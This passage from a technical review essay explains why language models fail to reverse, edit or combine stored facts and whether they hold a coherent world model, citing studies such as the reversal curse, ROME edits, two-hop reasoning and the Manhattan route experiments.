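Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation that follows from the gradient argument. Training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, so it may add information about B to the model's vector for A. The sentence doesn't require the model to predict A from B, so training on it need not add information about A to the vector for B.

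*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer model. If the model learns only that Alice's husband is Bob, and the same for other couples, it gives every wife the same score when asked for Bob's. The reversal curse disappears if the training text also includes sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences don't state who married whom, but they change which set of weights is the simplest that fits the data, and the new simplest set links Bob back to Alice.

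The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". In practice, the added sentences raised the rate of correct reversals in a pretrained model with a billion weights from almost zero to 50 percent.

The more common remedy is to train the model to predict in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. Another approach hides parts of a sentence and has the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained two models this way on the invented celebrities. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, then answered 86.4 percent of the reversed questions correctly,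 and Gemma 3 4B answered 45 percent correctly.

They also repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reversed question asks for, and accuracy fell to zero. This strongly supports the gradient argument, because the models still saw the same facts but never had to predict that name.

Even where hiding words worked, the two directions seemed to remain separate inside the model. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in Gemma a simple classifier couldn't distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the model had stored the fact twice. But they measured the vectors just before the model produced a name, and the two directions require different names, so some distance is expected.

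In recent frontier models the gap is much smaller, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had encoded. Without written reasoning, it could answer questions about 82.9 percent of them in the original order and 74 percent in reverse. Written reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. The reverse order was no harder with multiple-choice questions, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the link in both directions but struggle to recall it in reverse.

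The multiple-choice result could also be explained by the list of possible answers, which puts the missing name in the prompt. The model can then start from each name and check whether it matches the question, using only the direction it learned. The smaller gap in ordinary questions is harder to explain away, but well-known facts appear in more texts, and so more often in both orders.

### Damage to neighbouring facts

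When many facts share the same weights, the opposite problem arises, because an edit can disturb facts it wasn't meant to change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a small model trained on facts about an invented world. The world has 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings, and each fact specifies which entity is one to four places before or after another. The model learned the facts almost perfectly, and its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

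Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. Accuracy on facts that ROME was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points when the new neighbour was one place away from the true one, and by about 67 points when it was two places away. The edits distorted the rings inside the model, and accuracy fell further when the distortion was greater. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average.

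They found a milder version in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as that the month eight months after January is August (it is September). The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The 36 statements contradict what the model otherwise knows about months, so a single plausible edit to a large model would presumably do much less harm.

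These results suggest why it is hard to make an edit spread correctly. The ring lets the model infer facts it never saw in training, because each entity's position determines its relation to all the others. Moving one entity consistently would require changing many relations at once, but ROME is designed to change the answer to one question and leave everything else unchanged.

### Does it matter where the fact is?

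If facts sit in particular places, it seems sensible to find a fact and edit it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They located 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, using the noise-and-restore method that Meng and colleagues had used to design ROME. Then they edited each fact in different layers.

The layer where a fact seemed to be stored had almost nothing to do with which layers could be edited successfully. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in the success of ROME's edits, and adding the location of each fact raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time in every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for location to explain. But with three other editing methods, and when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it,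 location still explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. If so, an edit can succeed without removing the old fact. The weights may still supply the old answer, Paris, but more weakly than the edited layer supplies the new one, Rome. A question that depends less on the edited layer could then produce Paris again.

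The study measured success on the edited fact itself, so the choice of layer could still matter for dependent facts. Results from He and colleagues suggest that it does, since edits to early layers worked better for the first fact in a chain and edits to late layers worked better for the second.

The gradient argument explains well what a training step changes directly. It accounts for why an edit carries over to rewordings and negated sentences, and why documents that spell out a fact's consequences work better than paraphrases. It explains less about what a model works out while answering, as when written reasoning let LongCat-Flash-Lite combine facts that EngramEdit had stored separately.

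## Why can a model know two facts and still fail to combine them?

To answer a question that joins two facts, a model has to retrieve the first before it can look up the second. A forward pass goes through the layers in one direction, so the model may retrieve the first fact too late to use it in looking up the second. This explains many failures, especially in older models. But some recent models chain four or five facts in a single pass, and some failures occur because the model never looks up the second fact.

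### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two steps. John Lennon performed the song, and his wife was Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traced how six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights handle such prompts. The paper calls Lennon the bridge, because the answer depends on him but the prompt doesn't name him.

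They first removed questions that a model could answer without the bridge, such as when it also gave "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". They then compared the questions that the model got right with those it got wrong despite answering both halves correctly on their own.

To find out what a vector contained, the researchers copied it into the placeholder at the end of a different prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then described whatever the copied vector stood for. If it wrote about John Lennon, the vector had evidently encoded him. The method often misses what a vector encodes. In Llama 3 8B, it found the bridge in the vector for the song in only 46 percent of cases.

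Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. The table shows the average layer at which each stage first became visible.

| Stage | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lennon appears in the vector for "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes from "Imagine" to the last word, "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Ono appears in the vector for "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model succeeds, the early layers add Lennon to the vector for "Imagine". Around layer 10, attention carries this information to the vector for "is", from which the model will predict the next word. A few layers later, that vector contains Ono. When the model fails, attention reads from the vector for "Imagine" before it contains Lennon, so the later layers may receive information about the song but not about Lennon.

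The figure for early transfer in failed passes is the least certain of these. Biran and colleagues detected transfers partly by blocking attention and watching the output. When the model had answered correctly, they checked whether blocking removed the right answer, but when it had answered wrongly, they counted any change in the text, which is easier to cause. The delay in finding the bridge also varied between models, and in Llama 2 13B the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

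Another experiment supports the idea that failed passes run out of suitable layers. Biran and colleagues reran the failed prompts with a vector from a later layer inserted at an earlier one. A vector that already contained Lennon could then pass again through the layers that might identify his wife. For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and on which word's vector they moved, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of these successes must be due to chance. Still, the experiment gave the model no new information, so it already had the facts it needed.

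The steps may not always happen in that order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applied the same decoding method to longer chains. It reports that when Llama 3 correctly answered four-step questions, the final answer appeared in the last word's vector at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate fact appeared there only at layer 19.4. A model working strictly step by step would show the opposite order. Llama 3 may have reached some answers through direct associations. The decoding could also be misleading, because the copied vector passes through more layers in its new prompt, and those layers may finish a step that the original pass had only begun.

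### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

Lennon's marriage is so famous that a model might have memorised the answer to the whole question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore used invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts of a pair appeared in separate texts.

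For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the joined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both direct and step-by-step answers, so the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the training included only the separate facts, and the models were then tested on the joined questions.

The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on questions that combined them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

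Badly ordered layers can't explain such a complete failure. If training had scattered the facts at random, the fact about Russ would lie in an earlier layer than the fact about Hay about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the early layers on the marriages and only the later layers on the birthplaces, but the model still failed. They also trained the model to represent Hay internally when it read the question about Russ's spouse. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

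Three changes to the experiment did produce direct answers above chance. One was to put both facts in the same training document. The model may then learn to predict Showing straight from Russ, a shortcut that would remain after a later edit to Russ's marriage. Another was to skip the training and state the facts in the prompt, among ten unrelated pairs. The model can then attend to both facts in the text and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

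For the last change, the researchers joined a new fact to one the model already knew. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala, then asked about Scala's creator or year of release without naming the language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99 percent of the time and the old one about 65 percent of the time. It answered questions that needed both facts directly about 20 percent of the time, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall both.

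This resembles a knowledge edit more closely than the story of Russ and Hay does. If an edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the tower's location would be new to the model, but the model would already have learned that Rome is in Italy. A score of 20 percent is well above zero, but a small model can still learn the new fact almost perfectly and miss most of what follows from it when it answers immediately. GPT-J failed in the same way on MQuAKE's chains.

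Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, but finding Hay's birthplace requires Hay as an input. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this mismatch causes the failure, because a vector that is good for predicting a name may not be good for looking up facts under that name. When the model writes "Hay", the next pass takes the name as input and the mismatch disappears.

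In line with this explanation, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models that knew both facts combined them reliably when the second step stayed within what training had covered, and failed when it didn't. A real fact such as who created Scala was probably the second step in many sentences in the original training data, while Hay's birthplace was a second step only in the questions the researchers held back.

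### When the model cannot collect the pieces

Writing out the steps solved the Russ and Hay problem because the model could recall each fact when it needed it. A model can't always do this, as EpiK-Eval shows. That test trained one copy of a model on whole stories and another on the same stories in pieces.

Prato and colleagues wrote 1,800 short stories and cut them into 6,800 pieces, with titles such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3". They trained one copy of a model on the whole stories and another on the pieces. To answer how many times Tom went fishing, each copy had to write out the whole story before giving the number. Even with these written steps, the copy trained on pieces did much worse. At most 0.2 percent of the sentences it recalled on its training data were wrong, but on new questions it invented far more sentences than the copy trained on whole stories.

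Unlike the question about Russ's spouse, which specifies which facts to look up, a question about Tom's fishing trips doesn't specify how many sentences mention Tom or what they are about. Prato and colleagues blame the training objective. A model learns to predict the next word within a text. If one text describes what Tom did on Monday and another describes what he did on Wednesday, neither helps to predict the other, so training does little to connect them.

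They estimate that a model trained on the pieces would need 172 billion weights to match an 80-million-weight model trained on whole stories. This is a long extrapolation from models with no more than about 3 billion weights. The scoring was also harsh, since one wrong sentence in the recalled story meant the whole answer counted as wrong. Some language models already had more than 172 billion weights in 2023, but they learn from far more varied text, in which facts about the same subject often appear together.

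### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Some models do combine facts in a single pass. In the best-known case, Anthropic replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study, which tested each part of the chain of facts.

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened too, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. For the swap, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and copied the California features that appeared.

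They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. The swap shows that the two-step route was strong enough to decide the answer in this case. If the shortcut had been stronger, the model would have kept answering "Austin", much as an edited model can keep placing the Eiffel Tower in France. The study doesn't establish how common either outcome is. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes.

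In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested the same ability across many questions, excluding those whose first subject and answer might have appeared together in training. When a country linked the two facts, the best models they tested combined them 80 percent of the time. When a year linked them, as in a question about who hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the rate was 5 percent. Thousands of texts discuss a given country, so models have had more practice recalling facts about a country than about a year such as 1984.

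The ability also seems to appear late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch and asked them for a person's year of birth, either directly (one step) or by way of another person (two steps). Every model got at least 99 percent of the one-step questions right. On the two-step questions, most models scored close to chance, and only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

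### How many steps can recent models take at once?

Frontier models have far more weights and training text than that, and they do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. The facts are real, but hardly any text would combine them. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5 percent.

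GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7 percent of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. On three-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 34 percent and Opus 4 got only 7 percent. Every model failed on four-step questions. Newer models didn't always do better, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and says there is a small chance that it still did some hidden reasoning.

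The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without those numbers, Gemini's two scores fell to 46 and 18 percent. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or the elements, but they give the model more tokens to process, and so more vectors in which to retrieve and combine facts before it answers. In an ordinary model, they don't add layers, so they can't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence in one pass.

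Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables that listed every fact it could need. With the question and the tables repeated, it then took two or three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75 percent of the time. Following a chain was evidently easier for it than following a chain through its own memory. (With tables, the model only has to match words, which is a much simpler task.)

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could combine longer chains of facts than earlier models. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. One question starts from the city where Einstein was born. The model has to find the longest river through that city, the national capital farthest down the river, the inventor the capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number.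 It is allowed to write only the element. Other versions of the question start at later steps.

| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Almost any large model knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet adding that step to the question cut Astra's score from 62 to 20 percent, so the length of the chain must matter as well as how obscure its facts are. The figures come from 20 or 50 attempts at each version of a single question, so they give a rough idea of Astra's limit. Subramani puts that limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

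Subramani suspects that Astra owes this to a looped design, which runs the same layers more than once within a pass. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, though Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* still treats the architecture as rumour. Looping would do automatically what Biran and colleagues did by hand when they moved a late vector back to an early layer. A model that finds Lennon in layer 12 could look up his wife in layer 5 on the next loop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also proposes looped models as a remedy.

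According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's performance without written reasoning to its greater intelligence, not to recurrence. Subramani finds this explanation unsatisfying without a mechanism. Comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop could settle the question, but nobody has published such a comparison.

The older limit of one or two steps no longer holds for every model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that on another test, a chain of lookups, Astra scored perfectly with up to ten steps, while GPT-5.5 got 63 percent overall. The test's name suggests that it supplies its facts in the prompt, as Greenblatt's tables did, so the results may be weak evidence about facts stored in the weights.

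### Facts that a model has but cannot produce

A model also can't combine two facts if it fails to recall one of them. The Google study by Calderon and colleagues, which separates storing a fact from knowing it, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It found that when models get a single fact wrong, the cause is now more often a failure to recall it than a failure to store it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without written reasoning (the paper's introduction gives slightly lower figures) and 11 to 12 percent with it.

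Rare facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-viewed fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. The study counted a fact as recalled only if the model could also recall it in reverse. A chain uses each fact in only one direction, so failed recall should break chains less often than these figures suggest.

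Even so, at GPT-5's rate of 82.9 percent for questions in the original order, a model would recall both facts for a two-step question only 69 percent of the time (0.829 × 0.829), if recall of one fact didn't depend on recall of the other. Any difficulty in combining the facts would cause further errors. Biran and colleagues, and Balesni and colleagues, therefore checked whether models knew the separate facts before attributing errors to a failure to combine them.

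Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. It helped far less with facts the models hadn't stored, producing at most 20 percent of them, so it seems mainly to help models recall facts they have already stored. Their example question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't immediately produce Oasis might first write about Manchester and its bands in the early 1990s. Its later predictions would then draw on a context more like the texts from which it learned the fact.

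### What the written steps cannot supply

Written reasoning therefore helps with both problems. It helps the model recall facts it doesn't retrieve immediately, and it feeds each intermediate answer back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Much of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. Without written reasoning, this length has doubled about once a year, reaching three minutes with GPT-5.5. With written reasoning, it has doubled about twice as fast on software tasks.

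The draft novel puts the Moon 192,000 kilometres away and later breaks off at "From one full moon to the next the islanders counted". To continue with the right number in a single pass, a model has to take four steps: recognise the distance as half the real one, recall Kepler's law, apply it to the orbit and allow for the Earth's own motion. Most of the intermediate results are numbers, which Yang and colleagues found much harder for models than countries. Many texts also connect full moons directly with 29.5 days. A model could therefore know every fact involved and still write "twenty-nine", though one with Astra's range might not.

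If the model can reason first, none of these steps is difficult, but something has to prompt it to take them. The test questions in this field include the steps in their wording. For example, "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" contains both lookups, in order. But the sentence about the islanders doesn't mention distance. The model must recognize that a figure from page two is relevant to it, and no rule determines which of the novel's many other details are relevant too. This is the frame problem again, in a form that more reasoning steps don't remove.

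Written reasoning can't remove the problem because each word of the reasoning also comes from a forward pass. Before the model can read "the Moon is nearer, so the month must be shorter", a pass has to start that sentence without being able to read it. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to make the connection but doesn't guarantee that it will. Calderon and colleagues describe a related difficulty in knowing when to reason at length, since the model must first recognise that direct recall isn't enough. When asked about a Moon that has moved, the model immediately recalls a familiar number, and nothing about that number indicates a problem.

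A tester can look for this failure by adding hints one at a time. The tester first has the model continue the story directly, then lets it reason before continuing. Next, the tester asks whether anything earlier in the story affects how long the phases take, and finally tells the model to apply Kepler's third law. If the model succeeds only after this last hint, it may not connect the law with the Moon's phases. A model that succeeds once asked about earlier details could already apply the physics, and probably failed to recognize that the distance mattered.

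The hint also suggests that someone cares about the distance, so it would improve the answers of a model that had been imitating a careless novelist as well. The same hints should therefore also be added to the version of the question without the story. Even a model that detects the problem may not reach the right answer, since reasoning that starts from a strange premise sometimes returns to the old fact.

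## Do language models have one consistent model of the world?

A language model could know every relevant fact about the Moon, be able to reason at unlimited length, and still answer inconsistently if it represents the Moon one way for physics problems and another way for novels. Researchers have looked for a single model of the world in chatbots and in much smaller networks trained on taxi routes, planetary orbits or board games. Some found fragmented knowledge, while others found knowledge that was surprisingly consistent.

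### An improviser with many models

David Manheim makes the case for fragments in the forum post *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*. Manheim doesn't object to having many models. Someone choosing a restaurant reads reviews instead of simulating the kitchen atom by atom, and a biologist who wants to know what a hormone does to a patient uses rules of thumb about hormones, not the underlying chemistry. On this account, people have a coherent picture of the world because they know which model to use and when. (They don't always, as the firefighters' opposite answers about the same fire suggest.)

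Language models also switch between models of the world, but Manheim thinks they do it like an improvising actor, who changes character to suit what has just happened on stage. Given a physics question, the model answers as a physics student would. When a sentence seems to call for a journal citation, the model supplies one, making it up if it has no real article to cite. Further training can make some characters more likely, but Manheim doubts that it can remove the rest, because the model learned all of them from its original training text.

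Manheim gives the example of a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter books, and argues that a model that can answer it probably has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality. A commenter replied that GPT-3.5's answer had placed the ball "in the Harry Potter universe". The commenter added that, as a physicist who knows the books are fiction, they would gladly have tried to answer too.

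The same commenter blamed false answers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training in which people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If this training rewards an attempt more than "I don't know", the model learns to guess. The commenter added that the training can evidently be powerful, since it is very hard to get openly racist text out of these models. Manheim answered that the models do contain models of the world, just not a single coherent one, and agreed that this doesn't explain everything. A model also generates text one token at a time and can't take back a claim it has begun to make. Manheim suspects that a program that considered the next 50 tokens together before choosing ten would make up much less.

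These explanations predict different patterns of error. A model that has learned to guess will often be wrong, but its wrong answers may still agree with one another, whereas a model with several pictures of the world will contradict itself, even on subjects where one of those pictures is right. Testers therefore have to compare a model's answers with each other, because counting the false ones can't show which explanation is right.

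### Consistently wrong

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, define a world model by consistency alone. A model trained only on economic data from 2020 would give outdated answers about 2023, but by their definition it would still have a unified world model if those answers stayed consistent however people phrased the question.

They divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares:

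purpose + wording + the model's own uncertainty = 1

The first share comes from changes in what the user wants to know, such as how long a delivery round takes with ten stops instead of five. The second comes from rewording the same request. A model produced natural rewordings by translating each request through two other languages and back into English. A good world model should produce a large first share and a small second one. Of the five models tested, the larger ones had a larger first share, but the advantage was often modest, and the model with 70 billion weights didn't beat the smaller ones in every subject.

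This test doesn't compare answers to different questions about the same thing. Wolfram and Schein made that comparison with GPT-4o. They tracked its mistakes, which are more informative than correct answers because two answers that share a mistake probably have a common source. GPT-4o repeated its mistakes when questions were reworded, which suggests that something stable produced them, but it often didn't repeat them when the task changed.

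That is good evidence, but not proof, that GPT-4o doesn't have a single world model. A different task may need an extra step, and an error in that step would make the answers disagree even if both relied on the same knowledge.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tests models for contradictions in simple comparisons, such as which of two American cities is farther east or which of two events came first. GPT-4o scored 0 percent inconsistency on cities, 1 percent on recent dates and 14 percent on ancient ones. DeepSeek-V2, with 16 billion weights, scored 82 percent on cities and 84 percent on ancient dates. Some of these contradictions arose because many models had trouble with negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, so they may still have known where the cities were.

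An average score can also hide inconsistency. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) changed single details in short conversations, such as whether somebody had left oranges or watermelons in the garage, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. GPT-3.5 answered 71 percent of the questions correctly both before and after the changes, but it got a conversation and all of its altered versions right only 43 percent of the time. Much of this inconsistency came from a tendency to answer no. The model was right 94 percent of the time when the correct answer was no and 53 percent of the time when it was yes. The other models in the study were small, so the study gives little idea of how current models behave.

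### Directions from an impossible map

Nobody knows exactly what picture of the world a chatbot should have formed from its training text. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by training new models on the streets of Manhattan, whose structure is known.

Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes across it and wrote each one as a line of text, with a start, a destination and moves such as N, E or SW. One model was trained on the shortest routes. A second was trained on routes that were shortest after the length of each street was randomly changed to simulate traffic. A third was trained on random walks. None of the models was given the map itself. Given a new start and destination, the models produced a legal route 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the first model's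 routes were the shortest possible.

Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether its next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show how little this proves with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns take so long to fill.

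Two positions that allow the same next move may allow different moves later. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems of this kind, guarantees that some sequence of moves is possible from one position and impossible from the other. The researchers based two measures on this theorem.

The first test used two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones. A continuation counted as accepted if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1 percent, and the model failed if there was a single mismatch in 30 samples.

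For the second, they took routes that lead to different situations and listed the continuations that are possible after only one of them. The score, called recall, is

recall = real differences that the model respects / all real differences

They also tested how the models coped with detours by occasionally replacing a model's chosen move with another legal one and letting it continue. The destination could always still be reached. This was similar to making a driver take a wrong turn. Every street stayed open, although MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes the test as closing streets. The table gives percentages.

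| Routes in training | Next move legal | Same situation treated alike | Real differences respected | Routes completed: 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 20 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 5 | 24 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 100 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from each model's routes, adding a street wherever a route made an impossible move. The maps included streets that passed over other streets, and some labelled northwest that started out eastward. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

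The map shown in the main part of the paper comes from the model trained on random wandering, which also coped with detours. So a model can give quite reliable directions even when the map implied by its routes is absurd. How well this model seems to know the map also depends on the probability at which a move counts as accepted. When that threshold is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the model treats identical situations alike 79 percent of the time and still captures 97 percent of the real differences, which is close to knowing the map. The other two models never captured more than 34 percent of the real differences in those tests, whatever the threshold, perhaps because training on shortest routes teaches a model little about the other streets.

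The same study tested eight large language models, this time on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the seating. The researchers also gave it two different sets of clues that allowed the same seatings, and asked whether further statements could be true. It treated the two sets alike in only 21 percent of cases. The highest score in the results table is 53 percent, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although according to the text, every model scored below 40 percent.

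These scores overstate the inconsistency, because a case failed if even one of five further statements got different answers. If the five were independent, a model that gave matching answers on 73 percent of single statements would pass about 21 percent of cases (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). Differing on 27 percent of statements is still a lot for a puzzle with six possible seatings.

### Planets without gravity

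A street map is a long list of separate connections, whereas one short law governs the motion of every planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

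In Newton's physics, a planet's future path depends on the masses involved and on the planet's position and velocity relative to its sun. To test whether the model had organised its knowledge around these quantities, the researchers made up 100 small datasets in which the right answer depended only on them, trained a copy of the model briefly on each one, and looked at its answers for other planets. They call this an inductive bias probe, because an inductive bias is the kind of pattern a learner favours when the data fit several. A model organised around Newton's quantities should have given similar answers for planets in similar states, but this one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

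The researchers then trained the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions, and repeated the search on five samples of planets. It returned five different formulas, none of them sensible. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even mention distance. When a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

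Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion suggests, because all five samples came from one model's predictions after one round of training. The model may instead have had no law of force and simply predicted poorly, in which case a search for formulas would also return a different one each time.

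*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the form of the data. The earlier study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the model had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it did so only roughly (R² 0.86). A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points in the model's internal vectors, and without accurate distances the model could not compute 1/r².

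Liu and colleagues gave their own models plain coordinates and added noise during training so that the models learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. The table shows how accurately (measured by R²) they could read two kinds of quantity from a model's internal activity.

| Past positions in view | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
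| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a hundred positions, the model seems to have fitted an ellipse to them and continued along it, as Kepler would have. This gave better predictions than the Newtonian method it seems to have used when given only two positions, which was to calculate from the gravitational force.

A model that follows ellipses lacks Newton's law, but it still has a single accurate description, without force, of every orbit in its data. Failing to find the world model a researcher expected therefore doesn't prove that the model's knowledge is fragmented. It does suggest that the model would have trouble if a premise changed, because a model that only continues curves has no basis for predicting orbits under weaker gravity. Liu and colleagues suspect this too, but they didn't test it.

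Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three chatbots from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of an orbiting planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the rest. The prompt described the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, so the most likely explanation is that they didn't recognise that it applied. A model has to recognise the same thing in the story about the islanders. In Zhang's invented worlds, where the task was to find a law, newer models usually found one.

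### One skull, two networks

A network might give the right output for every possible input and still have its knowledge in pieces. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) think this is common. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they call the condition a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network represents the same idea several times, in separate pieces that it uses in different contexts. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent interfere with each other so that, for example, changing the colour of a person's hair in a picture also changes the leaves in the background.

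They compare this to software that contains many slightly different copies of the same routine, so improving one copy leaves the others unchanged. If a model used one routine for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, learning a better method in calculus wouldn't improve its arithmetic in physics. This is the same failure as when an edit to one fact doesn't change related facts, except that it affects a skill.

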